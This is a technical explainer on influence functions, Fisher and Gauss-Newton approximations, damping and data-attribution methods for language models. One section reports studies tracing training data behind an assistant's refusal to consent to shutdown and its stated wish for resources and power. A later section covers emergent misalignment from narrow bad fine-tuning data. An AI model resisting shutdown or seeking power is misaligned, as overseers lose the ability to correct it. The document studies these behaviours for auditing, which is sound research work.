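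Damping shortens the step because the quadratic approximation holds only near the current weights, and a very long step would leave that region. It adds a penalty on the step's Euclidean length to the penalty on its KL divergence, so the update is no longer invariant to reparameterization. For example, a weight w with a Fisher entry of 1 can be rewritten as u = 10w, which has an entry of 0.01. Damping of 0.01 shortens the step in w by about 1% and the step in u by half, although both parameterizations describe the same model.

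Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue. This adapts λ to the layer's scale, but a few large eigenvalues can dominate the mean. If 1% of the eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0.0001, λ is about 0.001, ten times the typical eigenvalue.

The same λ can also produce different amounts of damping, depending on how it is applied. To keep the Kronecker structure, Martens and Grosse damp A and B separately, adding √λ to each in the simplest version. If A has an eigenvalue of 1, B has one of 0.0001, and λ = 0.01, ordinary damping raises the product of the eigenvalues from 0.0001 to 0.0101, while factored damping raises it to 1.1 × 0.1001, or about 0.11. The inverse then multiplies a vector's component in that direction by about 9 instead of 99.

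Martens and Grosse first tried ordinary damping with K-FAC and found no good value of λ. They suggest that λ had to be large to compensate for K-FAC's errors, which obscured small eigenvalues in important directions. They instead used factored damping and rescaled each K-FAC update using a single product with the exact Fisher, estimated on the current batch. In a test on an image-compression network, updates without this rescaling gave no improvement unless the damping was very strong.

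Directions with small eigenvalues also matter for data attribution. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, used influence functions to predict how image classifiers would behave after retraining on part of their data. When they kept only the directions with large eigenvalues, the predictions became much worse.

Damping can also enter unnoticed. Instead of approximating the matrix, some methods iteratively compute the product of its inverse and a vector, using only products with the matrix itself. These methods converge to the exact damped answer, but this can take thousands of steps. Stopping after J steps of size α has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the added damping is 0.01, so a researcher who reports λ = 0.0001 has in effect used about 100 times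 as much. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by using EK-FAC to speed up the iterations, which then usually converge in fewer than 200 steps.

### The rank limit from sampling

Each sampled gradient s contributes one outer product ssᵀ, which has rank one, so a Fisher estimate built from m gradients has rank at most m. With 5,000 gradients and 16.8 million weights, the estimate is exactly zero along at least 99.97% of the dimensions. Some of these directions are flat, but others only look flat because no sampled gradient had a component along them, and we can't tell which are which from the estimate alone.

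Both operations then make the same error in the unsampled directions. Multiplying an update by the estimate gives a penalty of zero for any movement in those directions, and the damped inverse multiplies gradients there by 1/λ, the largest factor it can apply.

The limit on the rank depends on which gradients the code squares. Squaring the gradient of a whole sentence adds at most one to the rank, while squaring each token's gradient can add one per token. An exact sum over the vocabulary can add up to one less than the vocabulary size at each position.

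Diagonal and Kronecker-factored estimates can have a much higher rank than the number of gradients used to compute them. For example, gradients from 100 token positions can give the Kronecker factors A and B a rank of 100 each, so their product has rank 10,000. The other 9,900 dimensions come from the independence assumption. A researcher therefore can't conclude from a full-rank approximation that they sampled enough gradients.

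### Random projection

Another way to shrink the problem is to compress the gradients before building the matrix. The researcher draws a random matrix P with m rows and replaces each gradient g with the m numbers in Pg. The score that compares a training gradient g with a test gradient g′ becomes

(Pg)ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg′).

This discards the part of each gradient that P maps to zero, which covers all but m dimensions. Unlike K-FAC, it can keep correlations between layers.

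The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that random projection approximately preserves the distances between a fixed set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that this does not cover inversion, because projection also changes the matrix that the method inverts. Without damping, they prove, m must be at least the rank of F, and for any smaller m there is no limit on the relative error. With damping, the required m instead grows with the effective dimension,

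d = Σᵢ μᵢ / (μᵢ + λ),

which counts each eigenvalue μᵢ nearly fully if it is much larger than λ and hardly at all if it is much smaller. For example, suppose F has rank 5,000, with 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 4,900 of 0.0001. With λ = 0.01, its effective dimension is about 148.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples. A projection size of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to approach the best attainable results. In the example above, m would be between 1,480 and 14,800, and the upper end is larger than the rank.

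New test examples cause an additional error because their gradients can have components outside the range of F, the space that the sampled gradients span. Without projection, these components don't affect the score, because the training gradient lies within the range. Projection mixes components inside and outside the range, so some of the outside component leaks into the score. The leakage shrinks as 1/√m, but the proof again requires m to be at least on the order of the rank. In the experiments, the leakage fell quickly as m grew.

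All these guarantees compare the projected score with the unprojected score at the same damping λ. Stronger damping makes the two easier to match, but in Hu and colleagues' tests the scores usually predicted the results of retraining best at an intermediate λ. A projected score can therefore closely match the unprojected score even when the damping is too strong for either to predict those results well.

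## Influence functions and how they use the Fisher

An influence function uses derivatives at the trained model to estimate how the model would behave if a particular example had been missing from its training data. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain and compare, but for a large language model that takes a full training run per example. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017, as Grosse and colleagues recount.

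### Deriving the formula

Let L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimize it. If we add an extra weight ε to example k, training minimizes L(θ) + εℓₖ(θ), and we call the minimizing weights θ(ε), so θ(0) = θ*. Setting ε = −1/N removes the example by cancelling its term in the average.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε near zero,

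∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

[ ∇²L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²ℓₖ(θ(ε)) ] θ′(ε) + ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the example's own curvature drops out, which leaves Hθ′(0) = −∇ℓₖ(θ*), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. If H has an inverse, then

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ*).

This is the rate at which the best weights move as the example gains weight. Following that rate in a straight line to ε = −1/N gives the estimated effect of removal:

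change in θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ*).

To get from weights to behaviour, choose a measurement f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Its estimated change on removal is

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) justifies the differentiation with the implicit function theorem. If H is invertible, the theorem guarantees that θ(ε) exists and varies smoothly near ε = 0.

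### Ten numbers

Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. The model is a single parameter θ, and the loss on each number is ½(θ − xₙ)², so the best θ is the mean. At θ = 5, the gradient of the loss on the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will shift the mean by (1/10) × (−9) = −0.9. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so their mean is 4 and the true shift is −1.0.

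The prediction is too small because removing a number also removes its share of the curvature. The remaining loss has a curvature of 0.9, so the true shift is −0.9 / 0.9 = −1.0. In this model the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true shift, so with a million numbers the error is one part in a million. If we remove five of the ten numbers together, their predicted shifts add up to only half of the true shift.

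This is the Gaussian model from Martens's example, so the Fisher equals the Hessian and gives the same prediction. The empirical Fisher is the variance of the ten numbers. If the other nine are all 4, that variance is 9 and the predicted shift is only −0.1.

### How neural networks break the premises

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but engineers often stop earlier to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose training on the ten numbers had stopped at 4.5. Retraining without the 14 until convergence would end at 4, a shift of −0.5. That shift combines +0.5 from the additional training with −1.0 from removing the 14, so it understates the effect of the removal by half.

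The Hessian of a neural network often has no inverse, and even when it has one, negative eigenvalues can reverse the predicted change in the weights. Removing an example should move the weights towards higher loss on that example. But along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of −0.01, H⁻¹ multiplies the gradient by −100, so the formula predicts a large step towards lower loss.

Neural networks also have many minima. Retraining from new random weights can end in a different one even on the same data, but the formula only describes how the existing minimum would move.

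Finally, the change in weight must be small. One example out of billions has a tiny weight of 1/N, but a safety researcher may want to know the effect of removing every document about some subject. The straight-line estimate is less reliable for such a large change, as in the five-number example above.

### The question that the damped formula answers

In practice, researchers replace H with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G + λI, which is always invertible. For softmax outputs, G is the Fisher, so the influence formula becomes (1/N) ∇fᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

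This could be seen as a crude repair, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that the repaired formula answers a different question. Let θˢ be the weights at which training actually stopped. Their proximal Bregman response function gives the weights that minimize

(1/N) Σₙ D(θ, θˢ; xₙ) + εℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

D is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new logits exceeds its linear extrapolation from the old logits. For softmax cross-entropy, the label cancels out, and D is the KL divergence from the old model's predictions to the new model's. With ε = −1/N, the objective therefore rewards a higher loss on example k while penalizing changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training inputs.

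Both penalties are zero at θˢ and never negative, so θˢ is a minimizer when ε = 0, however early training stopped. For a small step δ away from θˢ, the average KL divergence is ½δᵀFδ, and the objective becomes

½δᵀFδ + ε δᵀ∇ℓₖ + (λ/2)‖δ‖².

Setting its gradient to zero gives δ = −ε(F + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ, which is the influence formula again. The estimated effect of removing an example is a damped natural gradient step that raises the loss on that example. Some unlearning methods apply such a step to the weights to delete data.

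The Hessian does not appear in this derivation because the targets are the model's own predictions, so the prediction errors that make H differ from G are zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as exact for this response function. The formula is exact only for the rate of change at ε = 0, so a finite change in weight still introduces some error. With the ten numbers, training stopped at 4.5 and no damping, the formula gives −0.95 and the response function gives −1.06.

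Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts. Three arise because influence functions approximate a response function that differs from retraining. It starts from the trained weights, penalizes distance from them, and holds the current predictions in place instead of continuing to train. The other two are errors in approximating that response function, caused by linear extrapolation and by computing the inverse product only approximately. In most of the neural networks they tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences from retraining. In a two-layer transformer language model, the largest part came from incomplete training.

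They also deleted 20 training examples one at a time and measured how the test loss changed. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and each alternative, for networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
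| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining correlations are noisy because they use only 20 deletions per network. For example, the multilayer perceptron's correlation of −0.55 probably comes from a few extreme points, since its rank correlation is 0.01. Agreement with the response function is much stronger, although the rank correlation for LeNet is only 0.52.

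Bae and colleagues propose the response function as the standard for judging influence estimates, and they argue that tasks such as finding mislabelled examples do not require an exact match with retraining. But the response function is local, like the formula, so agreement between them shows only that the calculation is accurate. This agreement supports the claim that a small push against a training example would make an answer less likely, but showing that a model trained without the example would behave differently requires evidence from retraining.

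### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Fit an EK-FAC approximation to the Fisher, once per model.
2. For each query, which is a prompt with a completion, compute the gradient of the completion's log-probability and multiply it by the damped inverse.
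3. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate training sequence.

This order needs only one inverse product per query, regardless of the number of training sequences. The last step requires the most compute, since calculating a gradient for every sequence in the corpus would take as much as pretraining. One shortcut was to consider only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses any influence from passages with different wording. The other was to compress the query gradients so that many fit in memory at once, then compare each training gradient with all of them. Searches using this second method covered at least 10 million sequences, still only a fraction of the corpus.

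Using the Fisher improved the results. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC scores correlated with the proximal Bregman response about as well as those from a much slower iterative solver, and better than plain dot products of gradients did. The top sequences from EK-FAC shared words with the query, while those from dot products had no noticeable relationship to it.

Several queries came from conversations in which an AI assistant had expressed worrying goals. In one, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences shared only short strings of words with this exchange, such as a passage about Anglican churches "existing under their own authority" in colonial America. For the largest model, the top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is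 sorry that its crew must leave, and a description of a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These two passages share little wording with the query but have a similar theme.

The pattern was the same for a query about a superintelligent plan to make paperclips and for one in which the assistant said it wanted to acquire resources and power. The largest model's top sequences were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the smallest model's top sequences for the paperclip query was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

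These comparisons depend on people reading a few examples and judging their themes. Grosse and colleagues also usually left out sequences whose influence came from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though the researchers could not tell whether these scores were errors. A translation test depended less on interpretation. The researchers took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. This influence was nearly zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. A factual query about water showed the same pattern.

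Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating the kinds of characters and AI systems described in its training data. They found no influential sequences about complex plans, which they regard as weak evidence against the assistant planning towards goals of its own. But they note that a planning ability might draw on so many examples that none would stand out.

Even the imitation did not depend on any one passage. An influence of 1 means one extra copy of a sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1 nat. In the influence distributions plotted for eight queries on the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Removing the scene with Hal would therefore barely change the probability of the refusal.

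They also found that influence depended on word order. For a query about an invented first president, training sentences had a strong influence if the name came after the description of the office, but no more influence than the name alone if the name came first. This might reflect a limit on what the model learns from such sentences, or a limit of influence functions, which describe only small changes around the final weights. The same caution applies to any ability that forms through large reorganizations of the network during training.

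The scores also apply to pretrained models, while the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. The scores help explain why a pretrained model could refuse to be shut down, but not why the fine-tuned assistant did.

### Models trained in several stages

Developers usually do safety training after pretraining, so tracing a finished model's behaviour to its pretraining data requires following the data's influence through both stages. A pretraining example does not appear in the fine-tuning loss, so it can affect the finished model only by changing the starting weights for fine-tuning.

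Bao and colleagues model that connection with a penalty. They treat the fine-tuned weights θ_ft as the minimum of the fine-tuning loss plus (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖², where θ_pt are the pretrained weights. At that minimum,

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

If the pretrained weights move slightly, differentiating this condition shows how the fine-tuned weights follow:

change in θ_ft = α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ × change in θ_pt.

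The ordinary influence formula supplies the change in θ_pt, so the complete score contains two inverses, one for each stage:

∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ_pt).

Bao and colleagues leave out the constants, which do not affect the ranking of examples. They replace both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and approximate these with EK-FAC.

In this model, the factor α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ determines how much of a pretraining effect survives fine-tuning. Along an eigenvector of H_ft with eigenvalue μ, it equals α/(μ + α), so less of the effect survives in directions that the fine-tuning data constrain more strongly. With α = 0.0001, a direction with a fine-tuning curvature of 0.01 keeps about 1% of the change, while a completely flat direction keeps all of it.

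Fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether the assumption was plausible. In two pairs of models, with 560 million and about 3 billion parameters, the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the pretrained weights' length. The penalty would have added 0.0184 and 0.0047 to final training losses of 1.61 and 0.82. The weights therefore stayed close in Euclidean distance, but this doesn't show that they minimize the penalized objective. A short Euclidean step can also change a model's outputs a lot if the Fisher is large in that direction.

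The method was tested by asking the smaller fine-tuned model factual questions and searching for sentences that state the answers. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage score ranked these sentences higher than the single-stage score, word overlap and similarity-based methods did. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the advantage nearly disappeared, because strong damping makes both influence scores behave like plain dot products of gradients. Even the best results were far from perfect, and the benchmark assumes that the model learned each fact from a sentence that states it.

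A document can strongly influence an answer that it contradicts, so a reader could easily misinterpret a high score. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the larger model answered China. The Wikipedia article with the most influence on that answer says that they are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The article's relevance to the question is not strong evidence for the method, because Bao and colleagues had already narrowed the candidates to articles similar to the query.

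Neither experiment on a fine-tuned model tested the method on safety training with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data and the data change as it learns. Grosse and colleagues describe a more general problem, which is that fine-tuning data leave most of a large model's weights undetermined. The result therefore depends heavily on how the optimizer chooses among equally good solutions, which influence functions do not model. SOURCE instead approximates the course of training itself, which suits models trained in stages. Bao and colleagues could not compare their own method with SOURCE because the code for SOURCE was unavailable.

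## How well influence scores identify the data behind a behaviour

Researchers check influence scores in three ways. They can retrain the model without some of its data and see whether its behaviour changes as the scores predicted. They can count how many of the top-ranked examples have a property that should matter, such as mentioning the fact in question. They can also alter the top-ranked examples and see whether this changes the behaviour more than altering random examples does. A method can pass one check and fail another. For example, a sentence about Paris being the capital of France is relevant to a question about that capital, but removing it will change little if the corpus contains a thousand similar sentences.

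### Predicting the results of retraining

The linear data-modelling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict retraining:

1. Draw K random subsets of the training data, each containing a fraction α of the examples.
2. Retrain the model R times on each subset, with different starting weights and batch orders, and average the result on a test query, such as its loss.
3. Predict each subset's result by adding up the influence scores of its examples.
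4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results across the K subsets, and average it over test queries.

An LDS of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in the right order. Only the order counts, so the predicted changes could all be ten times too large without lowering the score. The subsets usually leave out a large share of the data, so the LDS tests predictions for big groups of examples rather than for a single document.

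Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test whether a better approximation of the Hessian gives better influence scores. The answer was not obvious, because neural networks break the assumptions behind the influence formula even when the Hessian is exact. They trained small fully connected networks on a dataset of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 networks, 50 on each of 100 subsets containing half the training data. The networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so the researchers could add the approximations one at a time. To measure the error in the approximate Hessian, they multiplied training gradients by its inverse and then by the exact Hessian. A perfect inverse would return the original gradients.

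Closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave better scores. The Hessian itself did best, with the Gauss-Newton matrix equal or slightly behind, followed by the block-diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much of the total matrix error and the total loss of LDS came from each of the four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC, for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data.

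| Approximation added | Matrix error, 10 passes | LDS loss, 10 passes | Matrix error, 1,000 passes | LDS loss, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 training passes, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5% of the matrix error but 72% of the lost attribution quality, so a small overall matrix error does not guarantee good influence scores. This step drops the part of the Hessian that depends on the model's prediction errors, which are large early in training. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for only 5% of the lost quality. For softmax outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Fisher, so even the true Fisher may give poor influence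 scores on a model that has not finished training. Some of the lost quality may arise because the Gauss-Newton formula describes the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining.

The ordering may not hold for language models. Hong and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or transformers, and their results were most uncertain early in training and in deep networks, where they found the striking Gauss-Newton result. They also discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 instead of using damping, and did not try other thresholds. Studies of language models usually add damping, which would hide some of the differences between the matrices' small eigenvalues.

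### Finding examples with a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on language models by filtering the training data. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first had presumably learned these from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item were among those removed.

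The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and the researchers tested each with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of the top ten that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Gradient similarity compares gradients without a curvature matrix.

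| Correct and incorrect sentence | Test pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

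K-FAC did best on all four, which suggests that curvature helps. But in a smaller test, the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC raised average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%, so the advantage that Hong and colleagues found on digits did not reappear.

The data behind facts was harder to identify. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. For each fact, they counted how many of the top ten sentences contained both entities. The best precision was 35% for a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

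BM25, a keyword search, found reflexives such as "himself" with 100% precision and matched the best influence method on questions like "Which girls ran?", but it did worse on the other tests. The perfect score is partly a result of the design, because the researchers had identified the reflexive sentences by their wording. Still, if a behaviour depends on distinctive words, searching for those words takes much less compute than calculating influence scores and may work better.

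Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. For facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on the Wikipedia model contained both entities and 66% contained only one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common, at 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their scaling of all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Low precision can therefore mean either that the model learned indirectly or that the method has a flaw.

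The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, 62% of the sentences flagged by the filter for the "Which girls ran?" construction contained it, and the filter caught 62% of the sentences it should have flagged. The researchers trained each model only once, so training noise may also have affected the results. On the openly licensed corpus, the filtered model failed to recall 52 facts that the full model could recall, but recalled 30 that the full model could not. Filtering can help a model recall a fact by removing a competing answer, but some of the 52 losses may still be due to chance.

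Ranking by a difference in influence also requires a suitable wrong answer for comparison. Without one, precision fell substantially for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but much less for the other tests. An auditor trying to explain a long harmful reply may have no obvious alternative to compare it with.

### Randomness in training

Starting weights and batch order are random, so comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it mixes the document's effect with noise. Suppose removing the document lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.01 nats on average, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. If we average R runs with the document and R runs without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/R). Reducing this to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs of each kind.

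*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, instead of averaging away the noise between runs as is usual. It defines an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of some measurement with and without that example in the training data. This difference can be the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

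The choice of measure matters when an example affects how consistent training is. Suppose that with a certain document in the data, every run produces a model that refuses 50% of harmful requests. Without it, half the runs produce models that refuse 10% and half produce models that refuse 90%. Removing the document doesn't change the mean, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 40 percentage points. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, they predicted which examples would change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed their predictions.

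This approach suits questions about a training process, such as whether a dataset reliably produces a safe model. An auditor investigating one released model has a narrower question, because that model is only one of many the same process could have produced, and its behaviour may depend partly on chance that can't be traced to any document.

### Alternatives to approximating the matrix

*Unrolled differentiation* follows an example's effect through every step of training. Let rₜ be the rate at which the weights at step t change as the example loses weight. For stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η,

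rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + ηgₜ,

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the current batch, and gₜ is the example's gradient divided by the batch size if the example is in the batch and zero otherwise. Each appearance of the example adds to r, and later steps shrink this effect in directions where the loss curves upward. If the weights settle near a minimum, r stops changing on average when Hr = (1/N)∇ℓₖ, which is the influence formula for removing example k. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version of this link without assuming that the loss is convex, which helps explain why influence functions can work on neural networks at all.

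Unrolling does not assume that training has converged, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that it tends to work better than influence functions in experiments. It also takes more compute. MAGIC, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, is an unrolling method. Sindlinger and colleagues expect such methods to agree more closely with retraining but left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

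ASTRA, an iterative solver from Wang and colleagues that uses EK-FAC, keeps the influence formula but more accurately computes the product of the inverse damped Gauss-Newton matrix and a gradient. At each step, it multiplies its current answer by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, compares the result with the target gradient, and uses EK-FAC to correct for the difference. Repeating this removes the errors caused by EK-FAC's layer-by-layer structure. ASTRA still omits the parts of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out, because it solves the same damped Gauss-Newton problem.

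*Bayesian influence functions* avoid the matrix entirely. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, with a probability proportional to

exp( −Σₙ ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

where w* are the trained weights and γ controls how close the samples stay to them. The influence of example i on a measurement f is then

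−Cov( ℓᵢ(w), f(w) ).

If random parameter changes that raise the loss on a document also tend to lower the probability of an answer, giving that document more weight should make the answer more likely. In the earlier example of ten numbers with a mean of 5, sampling with γ = 0 gives θ a variance of 1/10. The covariance between θ and the loss on the number 14 is (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9, so removing that number should shift the mean by −0.9, the same value the influence formula gives. In general, the method matches the formula with a damped Hessian to leading order, but it also captures higher-order effects.

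On a small image classifier, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC did, but on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters they did worse. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the sampler, whose settings they do not yet know how to choose well. The Bayesian method took about five times as long as EK-FAC on the image classifier. On the largest language models they tried, it was about 100 times faster at scoring 400 passages against 18 queries, but retraining at that scale would have taken too much compute, so there is no comparable evidence about accuracy.

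### Tracing a concept instead of an output

All these methods measure influence on a particular output, so the top results may reflect its wording instead of the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil". Let a(x) be the activations at one layer on a test input x. The score for a training example z is

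∇⟨v, a(x)⟩ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

with gradients taken with respect to the weights, up to sign. It estimates how the example affects the strength of the concept on that input. As with ordinary influence functions, they approximate H with EK-FAC.

The researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Each of the four datasets was half benign examples and half bad ones, such as wrong medical advice or arithmetic mistakes. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed the examples with the highest influence scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Filtering made the answers substantially less evil with every attribution method tested, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets.

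Kowal and colleagues also derive scores that are much faster to compute. They replace H with the identity and drop the derivatives that link activations to weights, which leaves a comparison of v with the loss gradient at the activations. They then replace that gradient with the difference between the activations on the dataset's response and on the model's own response. The fastest version uses only the activations on the dataset's response, so the score is ⟨v, a(z)⟩. This version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence.

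The low-compute scores, which use no curvature, did about as well as standard influence functions in many settings. Much of the benefit in this test may therefore have come from knowing which concept to look for, rather than from the Fisher. An auditor who does not yet know what is wrong with a model has no concept direction to use, and a direction that represents the concept badly will identify the wrong data.

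### Changing the influential examples

The misalignment datasets were an easy case for filtering, because half of each dataset was bad. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic setting, where only a small part of the fine-tuning data is relevant to the behaviour. They studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions. Using EK-FAC scores, they selected the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage declining and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained the models with the data in the same order.

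Deleting and doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though these are the changes whose effects influence scores are supposed to predict. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models declined more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when they answered anyway. These effects were also larger than those of rewriting random examples.

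The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using one 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows its scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. "Selected" means the examples that should most encourage refusal.

| Change to the examples | WJB-Harmful, selected | WJB-Harmful, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
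| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples reduced safety less than deleting random ones. Rewriting them to encourage refusal improved safety, but it also lowered the score from 0.516 to 0.252 on XSTest, which tests whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Rewriting them to discourage refusal severely reduced safety, but on WJB-Harmful, rewriting random examples was almost as effective.

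Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the original influence score does not predict the effect of the rewrite. The success of rewriting shows that the scores can help find useful examples to rewrite, but it does not show that the original responses caused the behaviour. Deletion has a weak effect, possibly because many other examples teach the same thing.

### What an audit can conclude from a score

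An auditor who finds a document with a high positive influence on a harmful answer has good reason to read it and look for others like it. To find out whether the model would have behaved differently without these documents, the auditor would need to retrain it several times without the whole group, and compare the results with those from removing equally many random documents. Retraining a large model may be too expensive, and results from a smaller one could be misleading, since Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages change with model size.

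A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because relevant data can score low for several reasons. If 500 documents each have an influence of 0.01 nats, a single document with an influence of 0.1 nats will rank above all of them, even though their scores sum to 5 nats. Adding up scores by category of document helps with this. The method may also leave out the layers through which a document acts, or use damping strong enough to hide the document's effect.

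The search may also never have scored the document. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million of the roughly 146 million sentences in their larger training corpus, so any given sentence had about a 3% chance of being in the sample. Low scores across the sample therefore cannot rule out a rare cause. An auditor with access to training could estimate how often a method misses relevant data by planting documents with a known effect before training and checking how many the method ranks highly.

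## Elastic weight consolidation and parameter importance

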